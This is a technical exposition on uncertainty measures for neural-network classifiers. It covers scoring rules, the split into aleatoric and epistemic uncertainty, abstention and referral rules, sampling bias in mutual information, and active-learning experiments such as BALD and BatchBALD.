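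The second of these penalties is the log loss. It suits a doctor who wants to combine the system's probabilities with a blood test and so needs more than the top class. Log loss is a proper scoring rule, which means that no prediction has a lower expected loss than the true probabilities. Suppose the true probability of a tumour is 0.7. A system that predicts 0.7 has an expected log loss of 0.88 bits, while one that predicts 0.9 has an expected log loss of 1.10 bits. Log loss is also strictly proper, because every prediction other than the true probabilities has a higher expected loss. Zero-one loss, which is 1 if the top class is wrong and 0 if it is right, is proper but not strictly proper. Both systems have an expected zero-one loss of 0.3, because "tumour" is the top class in both predictions.

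In the tumour example, the 1.10 bits consist of 0.88 bits that even the truth would cost and 0.22 bits of excess, which is the KL divergence between the true probabilities and the announced ones. Every proper scoring rule splits like this. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, turn the split into a family of uncertainty measures. Write L(q, p) for the expected loss of announcing q when the truth is p. The truth is unknown, so each sample takes a turn as the truth while the system announces the mean prediction:

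$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} L(\bar p, p_t)}_{\text{total}} \;=\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} L(p_t, p_t)}_{\text{aleatoric}} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} \big[L(\bar p, p_t)-L(p_t, p_t)\big]}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

Total uncertainty is the system's expected loss. The aleatoric part is the expected loss that would remain if the correct sample were known, and the epistemic part is the reduction from knowing it. With log loss, the total, aleatoric and epistemic terms are predictive entropy, expected entropy and mutual information. With zero-one loss, they are the mean-probability variation ratio and its two parts. Another common choice is the Brier loss, which sums the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the outcome, coded as one for the class that occurred and zero for the others. Its total is $1-\sum_c \bar p(c)^2$.

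Here are the three splits for input A, with four samples of (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), and input B, with two samples of (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) and two of (0.05, 0.9, 0.05):

| Loss | Input A: total = aleatoric + epistemic | Input B: total = aleatoric + epistemic |
|---|---|---|
| Log (bits) | 1.36 = 1.36 + 0 | 1.24 = 0.57 + 0.67 |
| Zero-one | 0.5 = 0.5 + 0 | 0.525 = 0.1 + 0.425 |
| Brier | 0.58 = 0.58 + 0 | 0.546 = 0.185 + 0.361 |

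The zero-one epistemic part, like the vote variation ratio, is zero whenever the samples share a top class. Hofman and colleagues warn that such agreement can hide considerable uncertainty about the probabilities. For example, two samples that give tumour probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 agree on the class, but their mutual information is 0.27 bits.

For all three losses, total uncertainty depends only on the mean prediction. If the sampled predictions move further apart while their mean stays fixed, uncertainty shifts from the aleatoric part to the epistemic part.

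### Matching the measure to the loss

Researchers often judge an uncertainty measure across all possible coverages at once. They accept only the least uncertain input and record its loss, then accept the two least uncertain inputs and record their average loss, and so on up to the whole test set. The average of these recorded losses is essentially the area under a loss–rejection curve, and lower is better.

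Hofman and colleagues proved that the best possible order runs from the smallest expected loss to the largest. Their proof counts how often each input contributes. With n inputs, the one in position j is part of every average from the j-th to the n-th, so its loss carries a total weight of

$$w_j = \frac{1}{j}+\frac{1}{j+1}+\dots+\frac{1}{n}$$

These weights shrink as j grows. If an input with a larger loss comes before one with a smaller loss, swapping the two moves the larger loss to a smaller weight and lowers the sum. Only the order from smallest to largest expected loss leaves no such swap, so it minimizes the sum. With three inputs whose expected losses are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, the weights are 1.83, 0.83 and 0.33. The sorted order gives an average of 0.2, and the reverse order gives 0.4.

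The expected loss depends on the true class probabilities, which the system doesn't have. The best estimate of that loss is the total uncertainty, as long as it is computed from the same loss used for scoring. A team that counts errors should therefore rank inputs by the mean-probability ratio, and a team that scores log loss should rank them by predictive entropy. Input B has a higher expected error rate than input A but a lower expected log loss, so the first team should remove B first and the second should remove A first. With two classes the choice makes no difference, because the mean-probability ratio, predictive entropy and the Brier total all give the same order, as Hofman and colleagues note.

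The ordering result is exact, but total uncertainty only estimates the true expected loss, and poor samples make the resulting ranking less accurate. Hofman and colleagues also criticise the common practice of evaluating mutual information and other epistemic measures with loss–rejection curves, because total uncertainty is the right criterion for that task.

### Abstaining only where the model is at fault

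Chow's rule refers a badly blurred scan to the radiologist, who may not be able to read it either. *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction* (Franc and Paplham, 2025) proposes a rule under which the system would classify such a scan itself and refer only scans for which the training data were insufficient. The rule is based on regret, which is the expected loss of the system's prediction minus the expected loss of the best possible prediction given the true class probabilities.

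Under this rule, the penalty is the regret for an answer and a fixed δ for an abstention. The system minimizes its average penalty by choosing the option with the lower expected penalty for each input, so it should abstain exactly when the expected regret is above δ. The prediction stays the same as in ordinary Bayesian learning, because regret only subtracts the ideal predictor's loss, which the system can't influence. When the true probabilities are unknown and the system averages over its posterior, the expected regret is the epistemic part of the split above. With zero-one loss and δ = 0.1, the system would answer input A, which has an epistemic part of 0, and abstain on input B, which has 0.425.

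Answering A can be better than referring it, even though the answer is wrong half the time, depending on what happens after a referral. Chow's fixed loss of 1 per referral assumes that the radiologist's own mistakes add nothing that depends on the scan. If instead a consultation adds a loss of 1 and the radiologist still makes the unavoidable errors, at a loss of 10 each, then referring A has an expected loss of 1 + 10 × 0.5 = 6, compared with 5 for answering. Referring B has an expected loss of 1 + 10 × 0.1 = 2, compared with 5.25 for answering. In general, the expected loss is ten times the total uncertainty for answering and 1 plus ten times the aleatoric part for referring, so referral is better when the epistemic part is above 0.1, which is the regret rule.

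In an intermediate case, a radiologist who can order a sharper scan might avoid half of the otherwise unavoidable errors. Referring A would then cost 1 + 5 × 0.5 = 3.5, so the referral is worthwhile again. The quantity to compare with 0.1 is now the epistemic part plus half the aleatoric part.

### Limits on both risk and regret

Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, arrived at the same kind of mixture from a different problem. They wanted the largest coverage for which both the average loss and the average regret of the answered inputs stay within set limits. Let A and E be an input's true aleatoric and epistemic parts, so that its expected loss, or risk, is A + E. They proved that the best rule answers an input if

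$$(1-\lambda)\,A+\lambda\,E \;\le\; \tau, \qquad \tfrac{1}{2}\le\lambda\le 1$$

where λ and the threshold τ depend on the limits. The proof gives each limit a price (a Lagrange multiplier), say u per unit of risk and v per unit of regret. An answered input gains 1 unit of coverage and uses up u(A + E) + vE, so the system should answer it if uA + (u + v)E is below 1. Dividing by 2u + v makes the weights sum to one. The weight on E can't be smaller than the weight on A because regret is itself part of the risk.

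If only the limit on risk matters, v = 0 and λ = ½, and the rule is a threshold on total risk. If only the limit on regret matters, λ = 1 and the rule ignores the aleatoric part. The radiologist who avoids half of the unavoidable errors corresponds to λ = ⅔. With log loss, the rule rejects input A before input B when λ is below about 0.54, and B before A when λ is above it. The theorem assumes that ties have zero probability. Zero-one loss often violates this assumption because its regret is exactly zero wherever the system picks the right top class. An optimal rule may then have to choose at random among tied inputs.

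### Flagging unfamiliar inputs and choosing labels

Paplhám and colleagues also set out the optimal scores for out-of-distribution detection and for labelling. These scores involve quantities other than risk and regret because neither task is about the loss of the current answer. The table lists each score with the closest estimate available from sampled predictions.

| Decision | Optimal score | Estimate from the samples |
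|---|---|---|
| Abstain to limit errors | Chance of an error | Mean-probability variation ratio |
| Abstain to limit log loss | Expected log loss | Predictive entropy |
| Abstain to limit avoidable log loss | Log-loss regret | Mutual information |
| Limit total and avoidable log loss | Weighted sum of the aleatoric and epistemic parts | Weighted sum of expected entropy and mutual information |
| Flag inputs from another source | Density ratio | None of the three measures |
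| Choose the label that tells most about the parameters | Mutual information | Mutual information |
| Choose the label that most improves the retrained model | Expected error reduction | None without retraining or an approximation |

The density ratio measures how much more common an input is in the foreign source than in the training source. Suppose very dark images make up 20% of the scans from another hospital but only 1% of the training scans. Their ratio is 20, while the ratio for all other scans is 80/99, or about 0.8. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, flagging scans in order of this ratio, with the dark ones first, catches the most foreign scans at any given false-alarm rate.

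The density ratio doesn't depend on class probabilities. A dark scan with an obvious tumour may get a tumour probability of 0.99 from every sample, so all three measures are close to zero even though the scan is unfamiliar. A familiar but blurred scan can have high predictive entropy and a low density ratio. More training data of the same kind should shrink the epistemic part of the uncertainty, but it has no effect on the ratio. Mutual information can still detect unfamiliar images well if they happen to make the samples disagree, as in some of the image benchmarks run by Hofman and colleagues.

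For labelling, the best score depends on the goal. If the goal is to learn as much as possible about the model's parameters from one label, mutual information is optimal by definition, and Houlsby and colleagues derived it from this goal. But most teams want a retrained model that makes fewer mistakes. For that goal, the best score for a single label is expected error reduction, the average drop in test loss after retraining with that label. Computing it directly requires retraining the model once for every combination of image and possible label.

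Expected error reduction also equals the expected drop in regret over the whole test distribution, because retraining can't change the aleatoric part of the error. It therefore depends on how much a label improves the model's predictions on other inputs. A very unusual scan may have a large regret, but labelling it could barely reduce the expected error if the system will rarely encounter similar scans.

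### What mutual information estimates

With log loss, the true regret at an input is the KL divergence between the true class probabilities p* and the mean prediction:

$$\text{regret} = \sum_{c=1}^{C} p^*(c)\,\log_2\frac{p^*(c)}{\bar p(c)}$$

Replacing p* with each sample in turn and averaging the results gives the second form of mutual information. Mutual information is therefore the expected regret under the model, assuming the truth resembles one of its samples.

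The actual regret can be quite different from the mutual information. In an example from Paplhám and colleagues, the true probability of a cat is 0.9 and the model predicts 0.55, so the log-loss regret is 0.29 nats, or 0.42 bits. If all the samples predict 0.55, mutual information is zero, because they all have the same error. Regret also depends on the loss. In this example the Brier regret is 0.245, but the zero-one regret is zero because "cat" is the best answer at both 0.55 and 0.9, so better probabilities would not help a system that only has to name the animal.

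High mutual information also doesn't guarantee that more data will help, although many textbooks define epistemic uncertainty as the reducible kind. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, constructed a case with two types of input. All the training data are of the first type, whose labels are fair coin flips. The label of the second type depends on a hidden bit that has no effect on the first. Mutual information for the second type is 1 bit, the maximum for two classes. More training data of the first type would never lower it, but a single label of the second type would reduce it to zero. A hospital whose training scans all come from an old scanner could have a similar problem with scans from a new one.

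The optimal scores can select very different inputs even when they are computed with perfect knowledge. Paplhám and colleagues built a regression problem on a line in which they knew the true curve, the noise and the training density, so they could compute every score exactly. The curve oscillates quickly at the left end, training data are scarce around 0.4, and the noise is strongest at the right end. They fitted a model to 50 points and, for each score, selected the 20% of the line that it ranked highest. They measured the overlap between two selections as the length common to both divided by the total length covered by either. The overlap was 0.26 between risk and regret, but at most 0.01 between risk and each of the three other scores (mutual information, expected error reduction and the density ratio). Risk ranked the noisy right end highest, where a single label reveals little about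 the curve.

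## The cost of sampling and the error of small samples

In the theory of which score suits which decision, each score is an average over every possible dropout mask, or every network a team might have trained. A real system has only T samples, each of which requires a run of the network. A small T makes the scores noisy and, on average, too low.

### What a batch costs

A graphics processor can do the T runs in parallel, but a small device may have to do them one after another, as Weiss and Tonella (2022) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Neural Networks*. Ensembles multiply the work in the same way. In *Credal Ensemble Distillation for Uncertainty Quantification*, Wang, Cuzzolin and colleagues (2025) found that one network took 2.22 seconds to classify the test images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and that an ensemble of five took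 five times as long.

Summarising the samples takes very little computation compared with generating them. For 20 samples and ten classes, mutual information takes about 210 logarithms, while one run of an image network takes millions of multiplications. The system doesn't have to store the samples either. Predictive entropy and the mean-probability variation ratio need only a running total of the probability vectors. Mutual information needs a second running total for the entropies, and the vote variation ratio needs one counter per class. A team that has generated the samples can therefore compute all three measures, and computing time is no reason to prefer one of them.

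The vote ratio also requires only labels. If five commercial services each return a class name without probabilities, a team can still calculate the ratio from their answers.

### Noise in the votes

Suppose that 30% of all dropout masks vote against the winning class, so the true vote ratio is 0.3. The share of dissenting votes among T random masks has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.3\times 0.7}{T}}$$

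which is 0.14 for T = 10, 0.065 for T = 50 and 0.046 for T = 100. Halving the error takes four times as many samples.

This much noise can change how a system handles an input. A two-class system that refers every scan with a vote ratio above 0.2 should refer this one, but it accepts the scan 38% of the time with 10 samples, 8% with 50 and 2% with 100. With 10 samples, about one batch in ten also ends in a five-five tie, and in another 5% of batches the wrong class gets the majority.

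The vote ratio changes in steps of 1/T, which also limits where a threshold can be set. Weiss and Tonella set each threshold to wrongly flag a chosen share of correctly classified inputs. When they aimed for 10% on handwritten digits, their ensemble accepted 95% of the test images with the vote ratio and 88% with every other measure. Presumably all the networks predicted the same class for so many digits that even a threshold of zero flagged fewer than 10% of the correctly classified ones. Extra samples help only if some of them differ from the majority prediction.

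### Why the estimates are too low on average

Entropy is a concave function: the entropy of an average is at least as high as the average of the entropies. By Jensen's inequality, the same holds when the average runs over repeated batches of T samples:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[H(\bar p_T)\big] \;\le\; H\big(\mathbb{E}[\bar p_T]\big)$$

The right-hand side is the predictive entropy the system would get from unlimited samples, so the usual estimate is too low on average. One minus the largest entry of a vector is also concave, so the mean-probability ratio is too low on average too. The same argument applies to the vote ratio, with vote shares in place of probabilities.

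Both ratios are biased only if the top class can change from batch to batch, since the average share of a fixed class is exactly right. In batches of ten samples, a true vote ratio of 0.3 averages 0.29, but a true ratio of 0.5 averages only 0.38, because whichever class gets the most votes in a batch counts as the top class. With 100 samples per batch, the true ratio of 0.5 averages 0.46. Chow's rule with a threshold of 0.1 is nearly free of this bias because an input close to that threshold has a clear top class.

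Small samples underestimate mutual information by the same average amount as predictive entropy, because the expected entropy subtracted from predictive entropy is a plain average over samples and so is correct on average. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact size of this shortfall for independent samples as the average KL divergence of the T-sample mean from the mean of unlimited samples.

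When the samples lie close together, mutual information is roughly a weighted sum of the class variances. Samples lie closer to their own mean than to the true mean, so the variance of T samples is on average only (T − 1)/T of the true variance. Mutual information shrinks by about the same factor, which makes it about 20% too low for an ensemble of five, 5% too low for 20 samples and 1% too low for 100.

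The rule fails when samples disagree sharply. If half of all masks give a tumour a probability of 1 and the other half give 0, the true mutual information is 1 bit, but estimates from batches of five samples average 0.83 bits, 17% too low. If only one mask in ten gives a probability of 1 and the rest give 0, the true value is 0.47 bits and the estimates average 0.32, 33% too low. In 59% of those batches, all five samples give 0, so the estimate is zero.

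### Correcting the estimate

Because the shortfall varies like this, Christensen and colleagues note that no single multiplier can correct it. They use the jackknife, an old statistical method that estimates the bias by leaving out one sample at a time:

$$H_{\text{corrected}} = T\,H(\bar p) - \frac{T-1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H(\bar p_{-t})$$

Here $\bar p_{-t}$ is the mean prediction without sample t. Subtracting expected entropy from the result gives the corrected mutual information. For the tumour scan with samples of 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.6, the correction raises predictive entropy from 0.93 to 0.99 bits and mutual information from 0.17 to 0.23 bits. Mutual information rises by about a third, which matches the simple rule for T = 4.

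The jackknife needs no extra runs, but it can fail on very small batches. For two samples that flatly contradict each other, the formula gives 2 bits, twice the maximum for two classes. Christensen and colleagues warn that the jackknife may not remove the bias when T is small, especially if the predictions are nearly certain.

Bias corrections from other fields can have the wrong sign for the BALD score. *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information* (2026) estimates mutual information between two columns of data, such as two attributes of insurance customers, from a table of counts. That estimate is too high on average because unrelated columns can look related by chance, so the correction subtracts from it. The BALD score is too low, so the same correction would increase its error. The paper's formula for entropy does apply when only labels are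 available. Entropy computed from n labels in C classes is too low by about (C − 1)/(2n) nats, or 0.32 bits for 20 labels and ten classes.

When the mean prediction is confident, a small number of samples also limits how high mutual information can be, so a low score from a small ensemble is partly due to its size. Suppose five networks predict a tumour with a mean probability of 0.02. Their mutual information is highest, at 0.05 bits, if four predict 0 and the fifth predicts 0.1. With unlimited samples, 2% could predict 1 and the rest 0, giving the same mean but 0.14 bits. Christensen and colleagues proved for two classes that this limit keeps mutual information below expected entropy whenever predictions are confident enough, and their simulations suggest the same for more classes.

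### Fixed thresholds suffer more than rankings

Suppose a team tunes a threshold of 0.1 bits on mutual information with T = 100 samples, then reduces T to 5 to save time. An input with a true value of 0.12 bits used to score about 0.119 on average and now scores about 0.096. Because this average is below the threshold, the system now tends to accept the input, even though neither the network nor the input has changed.

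A ranking is safer than a fixed cutoff because the bias lowers every score. If every score shrank by 20%, their order would stay the same. In practice the scores shrink by different amounts, and noise swaps inputs with similar scores, but most pairs in a large pool are far enough apart to keep their order. A team that sends the 500 most uncertain images to annotators can therefore use fewer samples than a hospital that applies a cutoff to each scan.

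The easiest remedy is to set the threshold on held-out inputs with the same T that the system will use. The bias then affects both the threshold and the scores compared with it, though the noise remains. If a method's scores are on the wrong scale, more samples won't correct them. *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) found that dropout's mutual information was compressed into a narrow range, which might be adequate for picking the highest-scoring input but was poorly suited to a task that needed meaningful absolute values.

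### How many samples are enough

In most experiments, 10 to 50 samples are enough. Weiss and Tonella tried every number of dropout samples from 2 to 100 and every ensemble size from 2 to 50 on image tasks. About 20 samples or ensemble members brought the accuracy on accepted inputs close to its final value, except with the variation ratio, which needed more because it changes in coarse steps. In Gal's thesis, the error rate of a CIFAR-10 network similarly fell noticeably within 20 samples and settled at 7.71% by 100.

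Results on scans are similar. Mosquera Rojas, van der Voort and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy AI for Glioma Diagnosis*, varied T from 10 to 100 for a network that reads brain tumours from MRI. Average predictive entropy and its two parts levelled off at 20 to 30 samples, and the researchers chose 30. *On the Compactness, Efficiency, and Representation of 3D Convolutional Networks* (2017) found 10 samples enough for marking out brain regions. For two-class problems, *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025) used 200 samples and reported no significant change with 50 or 500.

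These plateaus appear in averages over many inputs, which hide the noise in each input's score. By the (T − 1)/T rule, average mutual information should be within 5% of its final value at T = 20 and within about 3% at T = 30, so a curve of averages would look flat by then even if individual scores still varied widely. For a true vote ratio of 0.3, the standard error at T = 30 is still 0.08.

*Active learning with MaskAL reduces annotation effort for training Mask R-CNN* (2021) came closer to testing what a one-pass decision requires, because it measured how far a certainty score lay from its value after 100 runs. The gap was largest below 10 runs, shrank until about 40 and then stayed roughly constant. A more direct test would draw two separate batches for the same inputs and count how many decisions differ. For the scan with a true vote ratio of 0.3 and a threshold of 0.2, two batches of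 10 lead to different decisions nearly half the time, and two batches of 100 do so about 3% of the time.

Estimating spread also takes more samples than estimating the mean. *Sampling-free Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation Using Approximated Variance Propagation* (2019) replaced dropout samples with a formula that carries the variance through the network layer by layer. On a house-price dataset, with 10,000 dropout runs as the reference, about 100 runs were enough to beat the formula's estimate of the mean, but even 500 didn't match its estimate of the standard deviation. The formula took about as much computation as 175 runs. These numbers are for regression and may not hold for classification, but mutual information is also a measure of spread, so it probably needs more samples than predictive entropy.

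### Cheaper samples

If only the last layers use dropout, the earlier layers give the same output in every run, so the system can compute them once and repeat only the rest. If the dropout layers account for 2% of the computation, fifty samples take the computation of 0.98 + 50 × 0.02 = 1.98 ordinary runs instead of 50.

This saving makes the sampled predictions less varied. *Uncertainty-aware abstention in medical diagnosis based on medical texts* cites a finding that in Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, dropout sampling beat the plain softmax only when every dropout layer was active. Gal compared the two arrangements on a small image network with 50 samples, and dropout after every layer gave the lower error rate. That comparison measured accuracy, so it is not direct evidence of how well the spread of the predictions warns of errors.

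Ensembles can also share computation by placing several final layers, or heads, on one common trunk, so that each extra sample requires running only one more head. Gillis and Trappenberg attribute the advantage of full ensembles to their variety, much of which is lost when the heads share a trunk. All the heads receive the same features, so if the trunk discards whatever makes a scan unusual, no head can respond to it. Snapshot ensembles avoid this problem by saving several versions of a full network during one training run. This reduces the computation needed for training, but each sample still requires running a full network at prediction time.

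Gillis and Trappenberg also cover methods that run the model once and take no samples. Some of these measure how far an input's features lie from those of the training data, and they rate these among the best for out-of-distribution detection. Such methods produce their own score, so a team that uses one no longer chooses among the three measures.

### Stopping early

A system that counts votes can stop as soon as the remaining votes can't change the decision. With two classes, a planned batch of 50 runs and a rule that refers any input with a variation ratio above 0.2, the system can accept an input once one class has 40 votes, or refer it once both classes have 11. An evenly split input takes about 26 runs on average, and the decision is always the same as after 50. Unanimous inputs still take 40 runs, and they are the majority in most applications, so the overall reduction in runs is close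 to 20%.

Reducing the number of samples further means tolerating some wrong decisions. Wald's sequential probability ratio test, from the 1940s, compares two hypotheses after every observation. Suppose each sampled prediction is a vote that either agrees or disagrees with the class the network predicts with dropout off, and the test must distinguish a true disagreement rate of 0.1 from one of 0.3. Each agreeing vote multiplies the odds in favour of 0.3 by 0.7/0.9, and each disagreeing vote multiplies them by 3. With error rates of about 5%, the system can accept an input if the first 12 votes all agree, and with error rates of 1% it needs 19.

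Stopping early saves nothing when a processor runs all 50 samples in parallel, so drawing them in groups of five or ten is a reasonable compromise. Early stopping suits votes best because each remaining vote can change the result by at most a known amount, whereas one extreme probability late in the batch can still shift mutual information considerably.

### Training one network to predict the spread

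Distillation moves the extra computation from prediction to training. A team trains an ensemble, the teacher, and then trains one network, the student, to reproduce the teacher's output in a single run. In the simplest version, the student learns the teacher's mean prediction. This preserves predictive entropy and the mean-probability ratio but loses mutual information, because the student outputs only one probability vector.

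Ensemble distribution distillation, which Malinin and colleagues proposed in 2019, keeps information about how much the ensemble members disagree. The student outputs the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over probability vectors. With two classes, parameters of (1, 1) make every tumour probability from 0 to 1 equally likely, and (10, 10) concentrate them around 0.5. The mean is 0.5 in both cases, so predictive entropy is 1 bit. Expected entropy can be calculated from the parameters without sampling, and is 0.72 bits for the first and 0.96 bits for the second. Mutual information is therefore 0.28 and 0.04 bits.

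This student is hard to train. In CIFAR-10 experiments by Wang and colleagues, its accuracy was only 75% with the ordinary training recipe and 91% with a specially designed one, while its teacher reached 94%. Their own student instead predicts a range for each class, from the lowest to the highest probability given by the five teachers. They measure disagreement as the difference between the highest and lowest entropy that probability vectors within those ranges can have. For input B, with two samples on each side, this gives 0.67 bits, the same as mutual information. If only one of the four samples disagreed with the others, the ranges and the score would stay the same, while mutual information would fall to 0.53 bits.

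The student classified the test set in 2.26 seconds, about a fifth of the ensemble's time. Wang and colleagues tested whether its disagreement score could separate CIFAR-10 images from photographs of house numbers. The score reached an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.90 for the ensemble's mutual information. The student's probabilities were less reliable, with an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 6.7 percentage points against the ensemble's 1.5. A hospital that sets its threshold by Chow's rule depends on those probabilities, so it would have to recalibrate the student first. One pass through the training data took the student 660 seconds, about as long as for all five teachers together, and the teachers had to be trained beforehand. A student also learns to predict disagreement only from its training images, so its predictions may be wrong on a very different scan.

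Researchers are applying the same idea to language models, where each sample takes a lot of compute. *Dist2ill* (2025) trains one model to reproduce an ensemble's average prediction on classification tasks. For open-ended questions, the model learns to write several candidate answers and their probabilities in one pass. *Efficient Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation for Large Language Models via Knowledge Distillation* (2026) measures disagreement among three to nine draft models, or among noisy copies of a single one.

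One ordinary run with dropout off takes the least compute. Mutual information and the vote ratio are always zero for a single sample, but predictive entropy and the mean-probability ratio still work, and those are the right measures for catching errors according to decision theory. Twenty samples are worth the extra compute for catching errors only if their mean ranks the errors better than a single softmax vector does.

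## Experiments on choosing which examples to label

Much of the early evidence on whether extra sampled predictions improve decisions comes from active learning, where a better uncertainty score means fewer labels to pay for.

### The 2017 comparison

Gal and colleagues trained a small image network on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They started with 20 labelled images, two of each digit. In each round they scored the unlabelled pool with dropout samples, added the ten highest-scoring images and their labels to the training set, and retrained the network from scratch. They ran 100 rounds and repeated the experiment three times.

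| Selection rule | Labels for 10% error | Labels for 5% error |
|---|---|---|
| Variation ratio (mean-probability formula) | 120 | 295 |
| BALD | 145 | 335 |
| Predictive entropy | 165 | 355 |
| Average standard deviation of the class probabilities | 230 | 695 |
| Random choice | 255 | 835 |

With three repetitions on one easy dataset, the variation ratio, BALD and entropy all beat random choice by about 500 labels, which is far too large a gap to be luck. The results can't establish the order of the three, because the variation ratio reached 5% error only 40 labels, or four rounds, before BALD. In a related run with 1,000 labels and a larger validation set, the variation ratio was again first with 1.64% error, but entropy (1.74%) finished ahead of BALD (1.80%).

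*BatchBALD* (Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal, 2019) reran BALD with the same batch size but a somewhat different network and training procedure. Over six runs, BALD needed a median of 250 labels to reach 5% error, 85 fewer than in 2017, and the upper quartile was above 300. BALD's label count therefore varied more between runs, and between laboratories, than it differed from the variation ratio's count in the original table.

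Cao and Tsang (2021), in *Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreements*, compared the same three measures and found no consistent ranking. On MNIST, BALD reached 90% accuracy with 190 labels, entropy with 200 and the mean-probability ratio with 210. On CIFAR-10, the ratio reached 70% accuracy with 5,700 labels, while BALD needed 8,800 and entropy 11,200.

Gal and colleagues also tested whether the dropout samples mattered by repeating the experiment with dropout off at prediction time. The sampled version was more accurate early on and at the end. However, it used dropout samples both to choose images and to classify the test set, so part of its advantage may come from averaging predictions. The comparison is also a little odd for BALD, because a single network has zero mutual information on every image, so all the images tie.

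### The skin-lesion study

The same paper includes a more realistic test on 900 photographs of skin lesions, 173 of them malignant. Gal and colleagues fine-tuned a network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They began with 100 labelled lesions, added 100 per round, and measured the AUROC on 200 held-out images. BALD improved faster than random choice and found more of the malignant lesions. After four rounds, the network trained on BALD's choices did better than one trained on every available image, perhaps because BALD had avoided lesions with noisy labels. But the AUROC depended heavily on which 200 images they held out, and they tried only two splits.

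They dropped the variation ratio from this study because it gave every lesion in the pool the same score. This seems inconsistent with their published formula, one minus the largest mean probability, which would give at least slightly different scores to different lesions and, with two classes, would rank them exactly as entropy does. A ratio computed from votes would give identical scores if every dropout sample predicted benign for every lesion. The code may therefore have counted votes or labels, in which case the first row of the MNIST table might not report results for the mean-probability ratio either.

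### Ensembles against dropout

Beluch and colleagues compared an ensemble of five networks with 25 dropout samples, using the vote variation ratio for both, and with the entropy of a single network. These are the numbers of labels each needed for 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10, averaged over five runs:

| Method | Chosen images | Random images | Labels saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble, vote ratio | 7,053 | 9,613 | 27% |
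| Dropout, vote ratio | 9,888 | 13,248 | 25% |
| Single network, entropy | 9,959 | 13,300 | 25% |

The ensemble is clearly the best, but much of its lead comes from being a better classifier, since it needed fewer labels with random images than dropout did with chosen ones. Each method needed about a quarter fewer labels with chosen images than with random ones. Choosing images also raised accuracy, averaged over most of the rounds, by 3.2 percentage points for the ensemble and about 2.3 for the other two methods. Choosing images with 25 dropout samples was not noticeably better on either measure than choosing them with one ordinary softmax vector.

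To separate the effect of choosing images from that of classifying them, Beluch and colleagues trained each method on the images the other had picked. In this test, which used a smaller network, the choice of images explained most of the gap between the methods. A dropout network trained on the ensemble's images did almost as well as the ensemble, and an ensemble trained on dropout's images did little better than dropout. Ensembles seem to pick better images, although the size of that benefit probably depends on the network.

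They traced the difference to two causes. Starting all five networks from the same random weights lowered performance significantly. Shrinking the networks to the number of units that dropout leaves active lowered it roughly to dropout's level. More dropout samples didn't help. Three separate networks still beat dropout, even when dropout used far more runs.

Pop and Fulop (2018), in *Deep Ensemble Bayesian Active Learning*, found that choosing MNIST images by dropout uncertainty selected some digits far more often than others, especially among the first 100 labels. A network trained on all 60,000 images was not especially uncertain about those digits, which suggests they were not harder to read, and the extra examples didn't make the final models better at recognising them. Pop and Fulop attribute the imbalance to mode collapse, where the dropout masks cover only one of the many solutions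 that fit the data. Pooling three dropout networks with different starting weights raised accuracy on both MNIST and CIFAR-10.

### Disagreement about the label alone

Mutual information rises whenever the samples give different probabilities, even if they all favour the same class. Hofman and colleagues argue that labelling should target examples where the samples disagree about the top class. They tested this with the epistemic part of the zero-one split, which is unaffected by disagreement that leaves the top class unchanged.

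Suppose half the samples give scan A a tumour probability of 0.6 and the other half give it 0.99. For scan B, the two halves give 0.6 and 0.4. Mutual information is 0.21 bits for scan A and 0.03 bits for scan B, so BALD would label scan A first. The zero-one epistemic measure is 0 for scan A, because every sample predicts a tumour, and 0.1 for scan B.

Hofman and colleagues ran 50 rounds with 20 dropout samples per image and averaged three runs. The zero-one measure needed fewer labels than mutual information to reach a given error rate on MNIST and on medical images of blood cells and tissue, and it did well on three further datasets. They scored the experiment by counting errors, which presumably favours a measure unaffected by changes too small to alter an answer.

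The experiment compared only epistemic measures, so it leaves open whether the variation ratio would have done as well. The variation ratio computed from mean probabilities is based on the same zero-one loss, but it measures total uncertainty, which includes the aleatoric part.

### Why the highest scores can make a poor batch

BALD was designed to choose one example, get its label and update the model before choosing the next. Retraining a deep network after every label is too slow, so most teams take the ten or hundred highest-scoring examples at once. This treats the information from each label as independent of the others. Three nearly identical images get nearly identical scores, so a team can end up labeling all three and learning roughly what it would have learned from one.

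Labelling the scans with the highest individual scores can waste labels on near-duplicates. Suppose four samples give scan X tumour probabilities of 1, 1, 0 and 0, so its mutual information is 1 bit, and a near-copy of X has the same score. For scan Z the samples give 1, 0, 0 and 0, which is 0.81 bits. X and its copy have the two highest scores, which add up to 2 bits, but labelling both yields only 1 bit because X's label already determines the copy's. Labelling X and Z would yield 1.5 bits, because Z's label can separate the first sample from the second, which X's label can't do.

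BatchBALD computes the information in the whole batch of b images directly:

$$I(y_1,\dots,y_b;\,\omega) = H(y_1,\dots,y_b) - \sum_{i=1}^{b}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H\big(p_t(\cdot \mid x_i)\big)$$

The second term is a sum because the labels are independent once the weights are fixed. The first term is the joint entropy of all b labels, which accounts for the overlap between images. Computing it requires running every image through the same T dropout masks. Otherwise the result would not reflect that when the network classifies X as a tumour under a given mask, it also classifies X's copy as one under that mask.

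Checking every possible batch is infeasible, so Kirsch and colleagues build one step by step:

1. Choose the image with the highest ordinary BALD score.
2. For every remaining image, compute the joint score of the current batch plus that image.
3. Add the image with the highest joint score, and repeat until the batch is full.

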